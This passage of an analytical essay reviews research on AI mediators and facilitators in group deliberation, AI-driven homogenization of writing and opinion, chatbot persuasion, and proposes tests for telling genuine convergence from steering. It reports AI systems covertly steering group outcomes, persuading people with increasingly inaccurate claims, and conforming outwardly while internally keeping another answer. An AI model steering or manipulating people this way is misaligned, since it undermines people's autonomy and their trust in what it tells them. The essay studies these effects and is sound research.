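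The true effect may also be larger than the estimate, because the method locates texts on the line imperfectly, and this kind of error tends to shrink an estimated effect toward zero. When the researchers applied the method to participants' opinions, the results correlated at 0.64 with the positions those participants reported. A similar test of whether seeing more majority-leaning statements moved people toward the majority has the same weakness. Its estimate was 0.058, again with a standard error of 0.07.

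The test could miss a bias in framing entirely. Two statements on asylum might both score halfway between agreement and disagreement, but if one dwells on families fleeing war and the other on pressure on housing, they could still push readers in different directions. Design choices can produce a slant unintentionally. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* traces a pro-life bias in notes written by the AI system Grok largely to a single guideline for writing them.

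Researchers could tell much more clearly whether a mediator steered a group by randomly assigning groups to mediators that use different models or different instructions about what to emphasize. If the groups still moved in the same direction, steering would be a much less likely explanation.

### AI facilitators in live conversation

Later experiments have brought AI into live conversations, with mixed results. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* reports two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide money among charities. The larger study compared an LLM facilitator that mainly summarized, one that watched for problems such as premature consensus, and no facilitator. Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement.

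All the groups had an incentive to agree, because groups that agreed more would have more influence over a real donation of $7,200. This may have left the facilitators little room to increase agreement. The discussions also lasted only five minutes, and the AI facilitators were standard models that hadn't been trained on groups' preferences. The result therefore doesn't contradict the Habermas Machine's, but it shows that adding an AI to a discussion doesn't automatically bring people closer together.

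The facilitators nevertheless affected where the money went, shifting the share for some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. That figure is the largest from an exploratory analysis, so it probably overstates the typical effect. Still, the groups divided the money differently while agreeing about as much as before, so an organizer who tracked only agreement would have concluded that the facilitators had no effect.

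An organizer wouldn't have noticed the facilitator's influence from participants' impressions either. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions where the facilitator influenced the outcome. Their main reason for preferring an AI facilitator was that it made the discussion more inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation.

AI facilitation looks better on a task with a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 26 of 46 groups with an AI facilitator (56.5%) chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups with no facilitator. The success rate was the same whether the AI worked with members individually or with the whole group. AI help can therefore improve a group's reasoning as well as its mood, at least when there is a right answer. Questions of value have no correct answer to check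 against, so accuracy can't be used to tell whether an AI improved a group's reasoning or steered it.

### Reflection before the discussion

An AI can also help people think before a discussion without taking part in it. Li and colleagues tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, or ending federal funding for public broadcasters.

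Everyone read a short neutral briefing and gave an initial opinion. They then spent seven minutes talking to an AI that asked reflective questions, answering similar questions in writing on their own, or watching an unrelated video. After a second survey, each group discussed the policy by text for ten minutes without AI, and its members then answered a final survey.

During the discussion, the distance between the most extreme opinions in a group narrowed by 0.56 points after AI-guided reflection, 0.45 after written reflection and 0.37 after the video. Li and colleagues suggest that AI-guided reflection may prepare people to build deeper consensus. They report statistically significant narrowing in each condition but no test of whether the conditions differed.

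The result for the video groups implies a standard error of roughly 0.14. If the AI groups' figure is about as precise, the 0.19 gap between the two has a standard error of about 0.20. A gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time even if the AI had no effect on narrowing. The three figures are in the order we would expect if reflection helped, but they are only weak evidence that it did.

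The measurement also begins after the seven-minute reflection, so it leaves out any change in the range of opinions during that time. If the AI had pushed some groups' members further apart, they would have had more distance to close in the discussion. But starting later also has an advantage, because the researchers used people's first answers to group supporters with opponents. Grouping people this way exaggerates disagreement, and much of that exaggeration should have disappeared by the second survey.

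AI-guided reflection affected when people changed their minds. During the seven minutes, 30.1% of the people talking to the AI changed their rating, compared with 23.0% of those writing alone and 17.4% of those watching the video. The video group caught up during the discussion. Over the whole session, ratings moved by an average of 0.73 points with the AI, 0.76 with written reflection and 0.79 with the video, differences well within what chance could produce.

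Li and colleagues take the similar totals as a sign that the AI didn't systematically steer people. The totals alone don't establish this, since people can move equally far in different directions. But in all three conditions, average opinion moved against facial recognition and Medicaid work requirements and hardly changed on broadcasting, which is better evidence. A strong push from the AI on these policies would probably have made the conditions differ. The comparison could have missed a small push, or any slant in the briefing, since everyone read it.

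Discussions were somewhat better after AI-guided reflection. On an index of justified claims, respect for counterarguments and attempts at compromise, 61.8% of the AI groups scored above the median video group. The language model that generated the reflective questions also scored the discussions, so its scores may have been biased towards habits those questions encouraged. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of a second model and of human raters, which reduces this concern. People who had talked to the AI were also more likely to look up outside information, so part of the improvement may have come from participants being better informed.

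Reflection with the AI didn't clearly protect like-minded groups from polarization. In the 88 groups without members on opposing sides, the average distance from the neutral point rose during the discussion from 2.08 to 2.39, out of a possible 3. The increase was smallest in the AI groups, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Groups with both supporters and opponents showed almost no increase in any condition, so having members on both sides seems to have mattered more than how people had prepared.

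People can come to understand their own view better without changing it, a benefit that opinion scores don't measure. One plausible example is a participant who at first strongly opposed live facial recognition because people in public can't consent to it. The AI asked how a supporter might weigh privacy against the ability to identify suspects. In the discussion, the participant acknowledged that the technology could help find criminals and missing people, explained why the potential for misuse still seemed worse, and again gave the lowest possible rating. The researchers chose this case to illustrate their findings, so we don't know how common it is.

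### How long the changes last

The Habermas Machine experiments and the reflection trial measured opinions at the end of a session, so we don't know whether the people who changed sides still held their new positions a month later.

The closest evidence comes from persuasion by chatbots. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a thesis from the University of Waterloo, describes conversations in which a chatbot argued about legal kidney markets and free trade. Most of the resulting attitude changes lasted a week, but fewer lasted until the surveys at seven and eighteen weeks. A mediator that presents several people's views might have a weaker effect than a chatbot making a case, or its effect might last longer because people helped write the result.

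A longer follow-up is feasible. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues returned to participants in a large deliberation a year later, during the American midterm elections, to study whether deliberating had influenced their votes. Researchers could do the same with an AI mediator, but they would also need to follow people who hadn't used it, since opinions change over a year for many other reasons.

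### Whether mediation is deliberation

Some critics object to the Habermas Machine regardless of how long its effects last. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call it "deliberation without citizens" because participants never argue with one another. In their view, people change position because an algorithm has calculated what they will find acceptable, not because another citizen has given them a reason.

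Participants write opinions with reasons, read a text that draws on other people's opinions, and write critiques that improve it, but they can't ask each other questions. If the woman who worked at polling stations mentions that first-time voters often seem unprepared, the others can't ask how many she saw or whether older voters were any better. They can't even be sure that the draft reports her experience accurately. Without a conversation to test her evidence, they have to accept or reject the machine's version.

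The critics also object to making agreement the goal. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overemphasizes agreement, confines participation to a private space, and limits people to producing and evaluating opinions. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that the machine misuses Habermas's name. As they read him, consensus is a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not a goal organizers should steer it toward. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar argument by Volpe, who thinks optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with each other.

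If designers train a system to produce agreement, we should expect agreement whether or not participants have reflected. That effect on the evidence matters more here than the dispute about Habermas. People's endorsement of a statement would be more informative if the system had not been trained to write statements they would agree with.

In *Computation and Deliberation* (BLOG@CACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra points out that the 2024 experiments didn't measure whether participants came to trust, respect or empathize with one another. He worries that the Habermas Machine may be merely a "consensus machine" that finds wording everyone can accept without addressing the underlying tension. Disagreement and emotional reactions can help people understand each other's values, so removing them might remove some of the benefit.

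Tessler and colleagues concede in their follow-up that private mediation may do little to build trust and empathy, but reply that it relieves people of pressure to please others and could include many more participants. They consider it an open question whether agreements need personal relationships to last. They also note that participants in the 2024 experiments usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

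These reports are some evidence against open coercion, but people may be steered without noticing. In the charity experiments, trust was higher where the AI had influenced the result. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarizes a related objection from Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg that participants may trust the mediator because they think it is objective, without understanding the choices behind it, such as how it ranks statements. Sætra similarly warns that people may examine a statement less critically if they believe its source is neutral. Researchers could test this by telling some groups that a human wrote the machine's statements and checking whether those groups criticize them more than other groups do.

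The trial by Li and colleagues partly addresses the complaint about empathy. People who had reflected with the AI reported slightly more empathy toward opponents than people who had reflected alone, both before and after the discussion. In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), people do more of the work themselves. Users draft a policy, and an AI predicts how 90 people it has interviewed would respond. Some users saw only the predicted levels of support, while others could also hear recordings of the interviewees explaining their views.

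In a preliminary experiment with 44 students, those who could hear the explanations reported taking other people's perspectives more and wrote policies that acknowledged more viewpoints. The sample is very small, and the students were competing for a bonus that rewarded predicted support. But the result supports giving participants other people's reasons as well as a count of their positions.

### Discovering agreement and generating it

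Enríquez and colleagues prefer AI that discovers consensus to AI that generates it. To discover consensus, an AI can collect short statements from participants, ask everyone to vote on them, and highlight those that win support from people who usually disagree. It then corrects a mistaken belief about how divided the group is without trying to change anyone's position.

The distinction affects how we interpret agreement. Suppose one of the five people in the voting-age group writes, "Schools should teach every pupil how elections work", and the other four endorse it before seeing any AI text. The AI's wording can't have caused their agreement. If they endorse it only after the mediator has put it in a draft, we can't tell how many would have supported it anyway.

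Discovery still leaves the AI some influence, since it decides which statements to show and how to group them. Discovery can also overstate support for the winning statement. Suppose participants submit 200 statements that each have 60% support in the wider population, and a sample of 50 people votes on each. The most popular statement will appear to have almost 80% support by chance alone. Organizers should therefore ask new people about the winning statement before relying on the result.

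A system that only searches existing statements may also miss a good compromise, such as the mediator's idea of starting with local elections. Tessler and colleagues list suggesting a new plan as a possible use of an AI mediator. They also suggest that a mediator could state where the group agrees and where it disagrees. Rewarding a system for describing disagreement accurately would reduce its incentive to understate it.

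The Habermas Machine falls somewhere between discovery and generation. On the researchers' scale from agreement to disagreement, 96% of its statements fell within the range of participants' written opinions, so it rarely took a position more extreme than any of theirs. But "local elections first" would also fall within that range, although no participant had proposed it. The measure can show that the machine found a middle position, but not whether a participant had already proposed it.

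An organizer can combine the two approaches by asking participants to vote on one another's statements before the mediator writes anything. If they already agree on teaching pupils about elections, the organizer can report that as agreement the AI didn't create. If they support starting with local elections only after the mediator suggests it, the organizer can report it as a proposal they approved, then check whether anyone in a new group comes up with it without the AI.

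## Studies of many people relying on the same AI

An organizer can test a mediator's idea by asking a new group to discuss the voting age without the mediator. But if its five members have already asked the same model about the voting age at home, they may all suggest starting with local elections, and their suggestions will still come from that one model.

Research on many people relying on the same AI often fails to separate the claims that AI makes people's texts, their stated opinions, and their values more alike. Suppose the firmest opponent of votes at 16 in a group asks an AI to polish her paragraph on the issue. The paragraph may end up reading like everyone else's, even though she still rates her support at 2 on a seven-point scale. If the AI also mentions a turnout figure she didn't know and she moves to 3, her stated opinion has changed, but her values may not have.

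Claims about AI making people more alike are easy to confuse. Grimmett reports in *AI may be making us think and write more alike* that chatbots are standardizing how people speak, write and think, but the source is an opinion paper by researchers at the University of Southern California. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled experiments and other studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, but these mostly compared what people made with AI, such as stories and lists of ideas.

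### Texts

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for young readers. Some wrote alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one story idea or for up to five. Readers then rated the stories without knowing which writers had used AI. They rated stories from the five-idea group 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful than those from people working alone, and the least creative writers gained the most.

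The AI-assisted stories also resembled one another more. Doshi and Hauser converted each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how close it was to the rest. Access to one AI idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, which is about 11% of the 8.1-point range among stories people wrote alone. With access to five ideas, the increase was still about 9%. Individual writers did better with AI, but their stories as a group became less varied. Similarly, jurors who copy an accurate AI can improve their own records while making the majority less reliable.

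De Rooij and Biskjaer later supported this result by combining 61 estimates from 19 studies and finding a small homogenizing effect. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports the effect as about a third of a standard deviation. By a rough calculation, about 59% of the time a random text written with AI would be more similar to its neighbours than a random text written without AI would be to its own. If AI had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

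The effect was stronger on tasks that limited which ideas would fit than on open-ended ones. A question about the voting age has only so many sensible answers, so it may be closer to the limited tasks, though creative tasks are a loose guide to political ones. PsyPost quotes the researchers comparing the pattern to fixation, in which seeing examples constrains what people think of next. Fixation would change which options people think of, but it wouldn't necessarily make them prefer the ones they had seen.

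Some of the similarity is only in style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Dehghani, 2025) reports on more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. When language models polished or rewrote texts, they kept the core content, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. This is the most harmless kind of homogenization for deliberation, since two people can write in the same style and still disagree completely.

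AI can also change what a text appears to claim. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics such as their favourite food and festival. Just over half of them saw AI suggestions as they typed. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. AI moved Indian essays toward unassisted American writing more than it moved American essays toward unassisted Indian writing. The statistical test treated 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, although they came from 118 writers, so the tiny p-value makes the result look more certain than it is.

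The AI's first suggestion for a favourite festival was often Christmas. Someone in Delhi who accepted it to finish sooner would have written a more American essay and stated a different preference, without enjoying Christmas any more than before.

An AI mediator that works from participants' texts could make this mistake on a larger scale. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) cites evidence that people who write with a language model make more neutral arguments. If all five members of the voting-age group used one to polish their paragraphs, the texts might be mild and similar, and the mediator might underestimate how much the members disagree. Their ratings on the scale would be a better guide to their disagreement.

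### Similar answers from different models

People who use different AI systems may still receive the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In their main comparison of 25 models, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models produced some version of "time is a river".

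Similarity scores like these are hard to interpret without a good comparison. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two answers about time will share vocabulary and format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead examines pairs of answers to the same request that express clearly different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

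This doesn't explain everything, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the famous example overstates how similar answers typically are.

Neither paper asked people for metaphors, and people might say "river" too. Another experiment, by the computer scientist Emily Wenger, gave tests of divergent thinking to 102 people as well as 22 models, according to *AI与人* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on AI and cultural sameness. The models' ideas were individually more original than the people's, but more alike as a set.

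On open questions, different models tend to offer similar ideas, just as they tend to share errors on questions with right answers. An organizer can reduce the problem with little effort by changing the prompt, which Schaeffer and colleagues found reliably increased the measured variety of answers. For example, a mediator could ask for several distinct compromises instead of accepting the first. This gives participants more to choose from, but all the options still come from one model.

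### Stated opinions

Persuasion experiments measure what people think after using an AI, so they come closer to the kind of convergence measured in deliberation. In an early example, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side.

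People who wrote with an AI assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for the side the assistant favored. They wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, so they weren't simply accepting every suggestion. The effect was strongest among those who finished fastest, but it remained among people who spent four to six minutes on the post.

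In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant had favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Even when the assistant contradicted participants' own views, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Liu reports that Mor Naaman, one of Jakesch's co-authors, has described an experiment in which a slanted autocomplete tool still affected people's views weeks later, including on the death penalty.

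It isn't clear whether the suggestions persuaded people or people persuaded themselves by writing a one-sided post. Either would matter in AI-mediated deliberation, where participants write opinions and critiques, possibly with their own AI assistant.

Conversation has larger effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 models and 707 political issues. They instructed each model to argue for a particular position, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People who talked to leading models of early 2025 moved 8.6 to 11.8 points further toward the model's position on a 100-point scale than people who had no such conversation.

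A month after one short conversation, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on people's views remained. If the effect was about 10 points at first, it was about 4 points a month later. A survey taken straight after a mediated session therefore probably overstates how much people's views have lastingly changed.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. But models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Special training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. However, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, judging by checks of 466,769 claims.

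This makes it harder to distinguish weighing reasons from being pushed. People seem to have responded to information, as people should in deliberation, but a model arguing for one side had selected that information, and some of it was false. If a made-up turnout figure persuades the firmest opponent to support votes at 16, she has changed her mind for a reason, but she may also have moved away from the attitude she would hold with full information.

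*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews similar research in the United States, Canada and Poland, where AI agents persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts. In other experiments, AI was more persuasive than political consultants and people paid to persuade. According to the review, most of the work concerns policy questions and draws its participants from Britain and the United States.

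These studies are good evidence that AI can shift opinions, but weaker evidence that it makes them more alike. Suppose a population's average answer is 50 and an AI argues for 100. If everyone moves up by 10 points, the average rises to 60 and the standard deviation stays the same. If everyone instead moves a fifth of the way to 100, the average also rises to 60, but the standard deviation falls by a fifth. The average shift alone can't distinguish these cases. And if people use assistants that favour opposite sides, as in the social media experiment, their opinions can move further apart.

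### Whether values follow

Over years, people and AI models could influence each other. Developers train models on what people write and on which answers they prefer. People then take ideas from the models, and what they write and prefer goes into the next round of training. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop could entrench a population's beliefs and values until the alternatives nearly disappear.

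In their mathematical model, many users and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps gathering evidence privately. The AI combines the users' beliefs and announces the result, which each user treats as independent information, although it already contains that user's own belief. The users' updated beliefs then return to the AI, and the same evidence goes round again. How strongly it returns depends on

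g = number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI

If g is 0.5, the AI counts a piece of evidence at full weight when it arrives, at half weight when it comes back, then at a quarter, and so on, which adds up to counting it twice. If g is 0.9, the AI counts it ten times. If g is above 1, the total grows without limit. The earliest evidence has gone around the loop the most times, so better evidence that arrives later can't outweigh it, and the whole population becomes confident of a wrong answer.

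With 100 users, g reaches 1 when each user gives the AI a weight of only 0.1 and the AI gives each user the same weight. Qiu and colleagues consider this a weak condition, but it assumes that the AI's total reliance on users grows with their number. If the AI instead averages its users' beliefs, each of the 100 has a weight of 0.01. Then g equals the weight each user gives the AI, and it stays below 1 as long as users discount the AI at all. Whether the theorem applies to real systems therefore depends on how training combines the preferences of millions of people. Like the models of herding, the theorem also concerns a quantity with a true value, and a question about what to care about may not have a true answer.

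Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents running on the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents started with opinions from Reddit on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round they consulted an "authority", also GPT-4.1 Nano, which summarized their opinions. On every topic, the agents converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, their average moved from the middle to about 0.9 out of 1. Averaging the opinions equally would have left it in the middle, so the model's own bias probably contributed.

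The simulation involved no people, and language models may agree more readily than people do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of AI agents, each starting from a human participant's belief, reached more consensus than the humans had. The task had a right answer, and an exploratory test suggested that the distortion might differ on subjective questions. Still, it would be unwise to use the speed at which these agents converged to estimate how fast human values converge.

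Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, which contains conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, kept those most related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. After each of three model updates, the trend turned downward. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed toward less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

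Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version may attract different uses, for example. The measure also tracks which topics people bring up, not which side they take. If an election leads thousands of users to ask about immigration, their messages become less varied even if they disagree about immigration as much as ever. The simulation does show opinions converging, but among AI agents rather than people.

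None of these studies measured whether people who share an AI come to care about the same things. Evidence that people were persuaded about policy can't settle this, since a person can change her mind about the voting age without changing her values. Some forces also work against homogenization. Liu cites the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, who points to new small-scale cultures that keep appearing despite globalization. Liu also reports that some people now avoid words that sound like AI. But avoiding these words, like adopting them, is a change of style that reveals little about people's values.

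### Delegates that agree when their users may not

AI delegates can converge without any change in the people they represent. Low and colleagues compared opinions written by AI agents on their website Habermolt, where the agents debate for their users. Agents wrote some opinions from their general notes about a user and others after interviewing the user about the topic. Opinions written from notes had an average similarity of 0.745 within a debate, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents working from notes began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

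Agents with more notes about a user didn't give more distinctive opinions. Outside agents, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, didn't produce more variety either. Their opinions had an average similarity of 0.747. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the models' own views of a topic rather than what the agents knew about their users. That is plausible, but only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who complete one may have more distinctive views to begin with.

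Users can correct what an agent has written for them, but only 8 of 91 did. The rest may have approved of their agents' work or never looked at it. When a user does make a correction, the website doesn't record whether the agent had misrepresented them or they had changed their mind. Low and colleagues tested how well the final statements represented participants by having AI judges compare the statements with the agents' opinions and notes. Nobody asked the users, so the test could miss an error that appeared in both the opinions and the notes.

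AI agents that give the same final answer may not agree. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of language models that had switched to a majority's answer, and often still detected their original answer there. This doesn't show that the models still believed the original answer, but it resembles the public compliance of Asch's students closely enough to make a count of final answers suspect. A small change in procedure also had a large effect. One model switched to the majority's answer on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't.

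One response is to stop treating agreement as the goal. In *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents play people whom a policy would affect, each with a background and values, and debate the policy. An agent that leaves an objection unanswered has to concede it. If the proposals still conflict after the debate, the system reports the conflict as a finding, with each side's reasons. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) gives a good argument for reporting reasons. A split vote doesn't show whether some agents misread the case or all of them understood it but ranked the values differently, and these call for different remedies.

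This disagreement is more informative than a bland consensus would have been, but just as artificial. The system or its user chooses the characters, and a viewpoint left out at that stage can't enter later. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that the debates carry the biases of the underlying models, and that nobody should treat the results as a consultation of the population. Even if KITA AI found no common ground on the voting age, five real people might find some.

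Language models also connect reasons to policies differently from people who have deliberated. *Künstliche Intelligenz wirkt vernünftig. Aber denkt sie wie wir?* (Veri, 2026) describes a study by Veri and Gustavo Kreia Umbelino in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared 60 models with 190 citizens from nine deliberative forums, using the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures how well a group's policy preferences fit its reasons. Only four models reproduced the citizens' patterns in more than 60% of the tests.

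Veri and Umbelino chose the nine forums from 24 because deliberation had clearly made their members' reasoning more consistent. This is a demanding standard, and many people who haven't deliberated might also fail to meet it. The result concerns patterns across a group, so it doesn't show how well a delegate would represent one user it had interviewed. But it counts against using a model's unaided answers to predict what citizens would conclude after deliberating.

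### What carries over to a group with a mediator

The studies of writing and persuasion apply most directly to the period before a group meets. If participants have already consulted the same AI, their first opinions may share a source, but a survey at the start of the session would record them as independent. Comparing surveys from before and after the session would then miss any convergence the AI had already caused.

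The British experiments also suggest how far a mediator's drafts could move people. Participants changed their answers after about nine minutes, less time than the Habermas Machine's procedure takes. A group statement is more like a written message than a conversation, but the experiments' 200-word messages still moved people by roughly 7 points. A mediator's draft should usually have a smaller effect, because it has to appeal to people on several sides, while those messages argued for only one. The Habermas Machine's bias test was too imprecise to rule out this smaller effect.

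None of these experiments let people compare what the AI had told them in a group. Discussion might correct the AI's influence. For example, if an assistant has given one participant a false turnout figure, another who has worked at polling stations may recognize the mistake. But discussion might also spread the influence, because a participant who repeats the figure sounds like a second source for it.

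The outcome could depend on how many participants had heard the same thing. Stasser and Titus's work on hidden profiles suggests that groups mostly discuss information their members already share. An AI that gives everyone the same argument in advance adds to that shared information, so the group would probably spend its time on that argument and overlook what only one member knows, such as the situation of a 16-year-old carer whom that member has met.

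Researchers could test whether discussion undoes a shared AI's influence by randomly assigning groups to consult one shared AI, several different ones or none before they deliberate. They would need to record each person's position before the consultation, after it and after the discussion. If the groups that shared an AI held similar positions at first but diverged during discussion, discussion would be undoing some of the AI's influence. If they stayed similar while the other groups diverged, it would not.

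## Criteria for counting convergence as extrapolation

Random assignment can isolate a single cause of convergence, such as a shared AI or a persuasive first speaker. But an organizer who wants to treat a group's agreement as evidence of what its members would want on full reflection has to rule out several causes at once. The seven criteria below are a proposed way to do this, not an established standard, and their thresholds are judgement calls. No criterion is enough alone, because each could be met by some kind of homogenization.

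### 1. The group converges more than a retest control

To allow for the retest effect, organizers can subtract the convergence of people who only answer the surveys:

excess convergence = fall in variance with deliberation − fall in variance without it

In the 2022 poll on virtual worlds, the median result was negative.

Other signs of moderation also need the control group's result subtracted. *Beyond Polarization* also measures how strongly high first answers tend to fall and low ones to rise, using a correlation that would be about 0.71 if everyone answered at random both times. In 2022 the median was 0.59 for participants and 0.58 for controls. Without the controls, deliberation would have appeared to soften extreme views a great deal.

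When organizers deliberately group opponents together, a badly chosen control group can make this test misleading. Suppose a quarter of the variance in first answers is chance error. Two people chosen because they answered 4 points apart will then answer about 3 points apart the second time, on average, even if they never speak. Controls drawn from the general population won't show this narrowing, so organizers should sort the controls into imaginary groups by the same rule they used for the real ones.

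Even with good controls, a group that simply copied its most confident member would pass.

### 2. The change appears in private answers and lasts for weeks

Some participants give agreeable answers to please the group or the organizers. Surveying all participants privately right after the session, and again about six weeks later, should remove much of this bias. The controls need to answer at the same times, because views may change over six weeks even without deliberation.

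Some fading is normal, so requiring all of the convergence to last would be too strict. A reasonable threshold is that half of the excess remains. The chatbot effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would have fallen below this threshold after a month.

Answers should also be private from the organizers. Participants could use a code that links their surveys without revealing who they are.

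Homogenized views can last too, as the risky shift did in the experiments by Wallach, Kogan and Bem. Agreement can also last because of an outside influence, such as a chatbot that all the participants keep asking about the voting age after they go home. The later survey should therefore include questions about what participants have read and which AI systems they have used.

### 3. Groups that start apart finish together

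If people converge because they are following their own group, where they end up should depend on who was in it. Suppose a population's answers on a seven-point scale have a variance of 4, and organizers randomly divide people into groups of five. The averages of these groups already differ before anyone speaks:

variance of group averages = population variance / group size = 4 / 5 = 0.8

What happens to this figure depends on how people converge:

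| What the members do | Variance within groups | Variance of group averages |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their first answers | 4 | 0.8 |
| Adopt their group's average | 0 | 0.8 |
| Copy the first speaker | 0 | 4 |
| Reach one considered view | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |
| Adopt one AI's position | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

Averaging opinions within groups of five doesn't change the variance between group averages. Copying the first speaker increases it fivefold, because each group's final position is then one random person's opinion. If everyone reaches the same considered view, the group averages differ only because of chance errors in the final answers. With an error variance of 0.5 per person, the variance between group averages would be 0.1.

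An organizer doesn't need many groups to tell these cases apart. If the true variance is 0.8, a sample of 30 groups will usually give an estimate between 0.4 and 1.3. Plotting each group's final average against its starting average also helps. The slope should be about 1 if members average their views or copy the first speaker, and about 0 if the starting majority made no difference.

People's considered views may differ, so a good test shouldn't penalize a group for honest disagreement. If the final variance within randomly formed groups of five is 2, chance alone should give the group averages a variance of 2/5, or 0.4. A variance well above that would mean that a person's final answer depended on which group she joined.

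This test can't distinguish a considered view from AI steering. If one mediator persuades every group to support starting with local elections, the group averages will barely differ, just as they would if everyone had reached that view by careful thought. Adding more groups wouldn't help, because they would all have the same mediator.

### 4. The result survives a different AI

Organizers can detect steering by randomly assigning groups to different models, instructions and first drafts, and comparing where the groups finish. They should decide in advance how big a difference they will ignore, say half a point, and require the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie within that margin. This is stricter than finding no statistically significant difference, which a small study could do even if the bias were large. If group averages vary by 0.8 and the AI makes no difference,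 about 68 groups in each condition give an 80% chance of passing.

Some groups should have no AI. In the charity experiments of *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, the same model facilitated groups under two sets of instructions. One version lowered the share for the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points compared with groups that had no facilitator, and the other lowered it by 3.8. Comparing only the two versions would have shown a gap of 1.7 points and missed most of the influence.

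Switching to another company's model may not remove a bias. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* tested nine models from five families by asking them to improve people's social media posts while preserving the meaning. The models mostly pushed the posts in similar directions, for example towards feminism and against atheism. The opinions the models gave when asked correlated only moderately (0.41) with the direction of their edits. On atheism, they gave favourable opinions but tended to edit posts against it.

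Adding an ideological viewpoint to the instructions shifted the bias in predictable directions. This suggests a tougher test, in which organizers deliberately bias one mediator towards votes at 16 and another against. If both sets of groups still reach the same conclusion, steering by the mediator is a poor explanation for their agreement.

The comparison should use people's final positions, since a slant too small to notice in one draft can build up over several rounds. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an AI moves each opinion a tenth of the way towards 1 before others see it. In each round, people give 20% of the weight to their own first opinion and 80% to the edited opinions they see from others. One edit moves an opinion from 0.5 to 0.55, but the group eventually settles at about 0.64.

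### 5. People respond to reasons more than to numbers

Participants should be able to explain privately what changed their minds. Organizers can check whether reasons had more effect than how many people agreed by having each participant read an argument from an earlier group. They would randomly vary whether the argument was strong or weak, as judged by people on both sides, and whether one or four of that group's five members had accepted it. If strong arguments move people 0.6 points further than weak ones, while three extra supporters add only 0.2, herding is unlikely to be the main cause.

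The test works best on questions of value, since responding to numbers can be perfectly sensible on factual ones.

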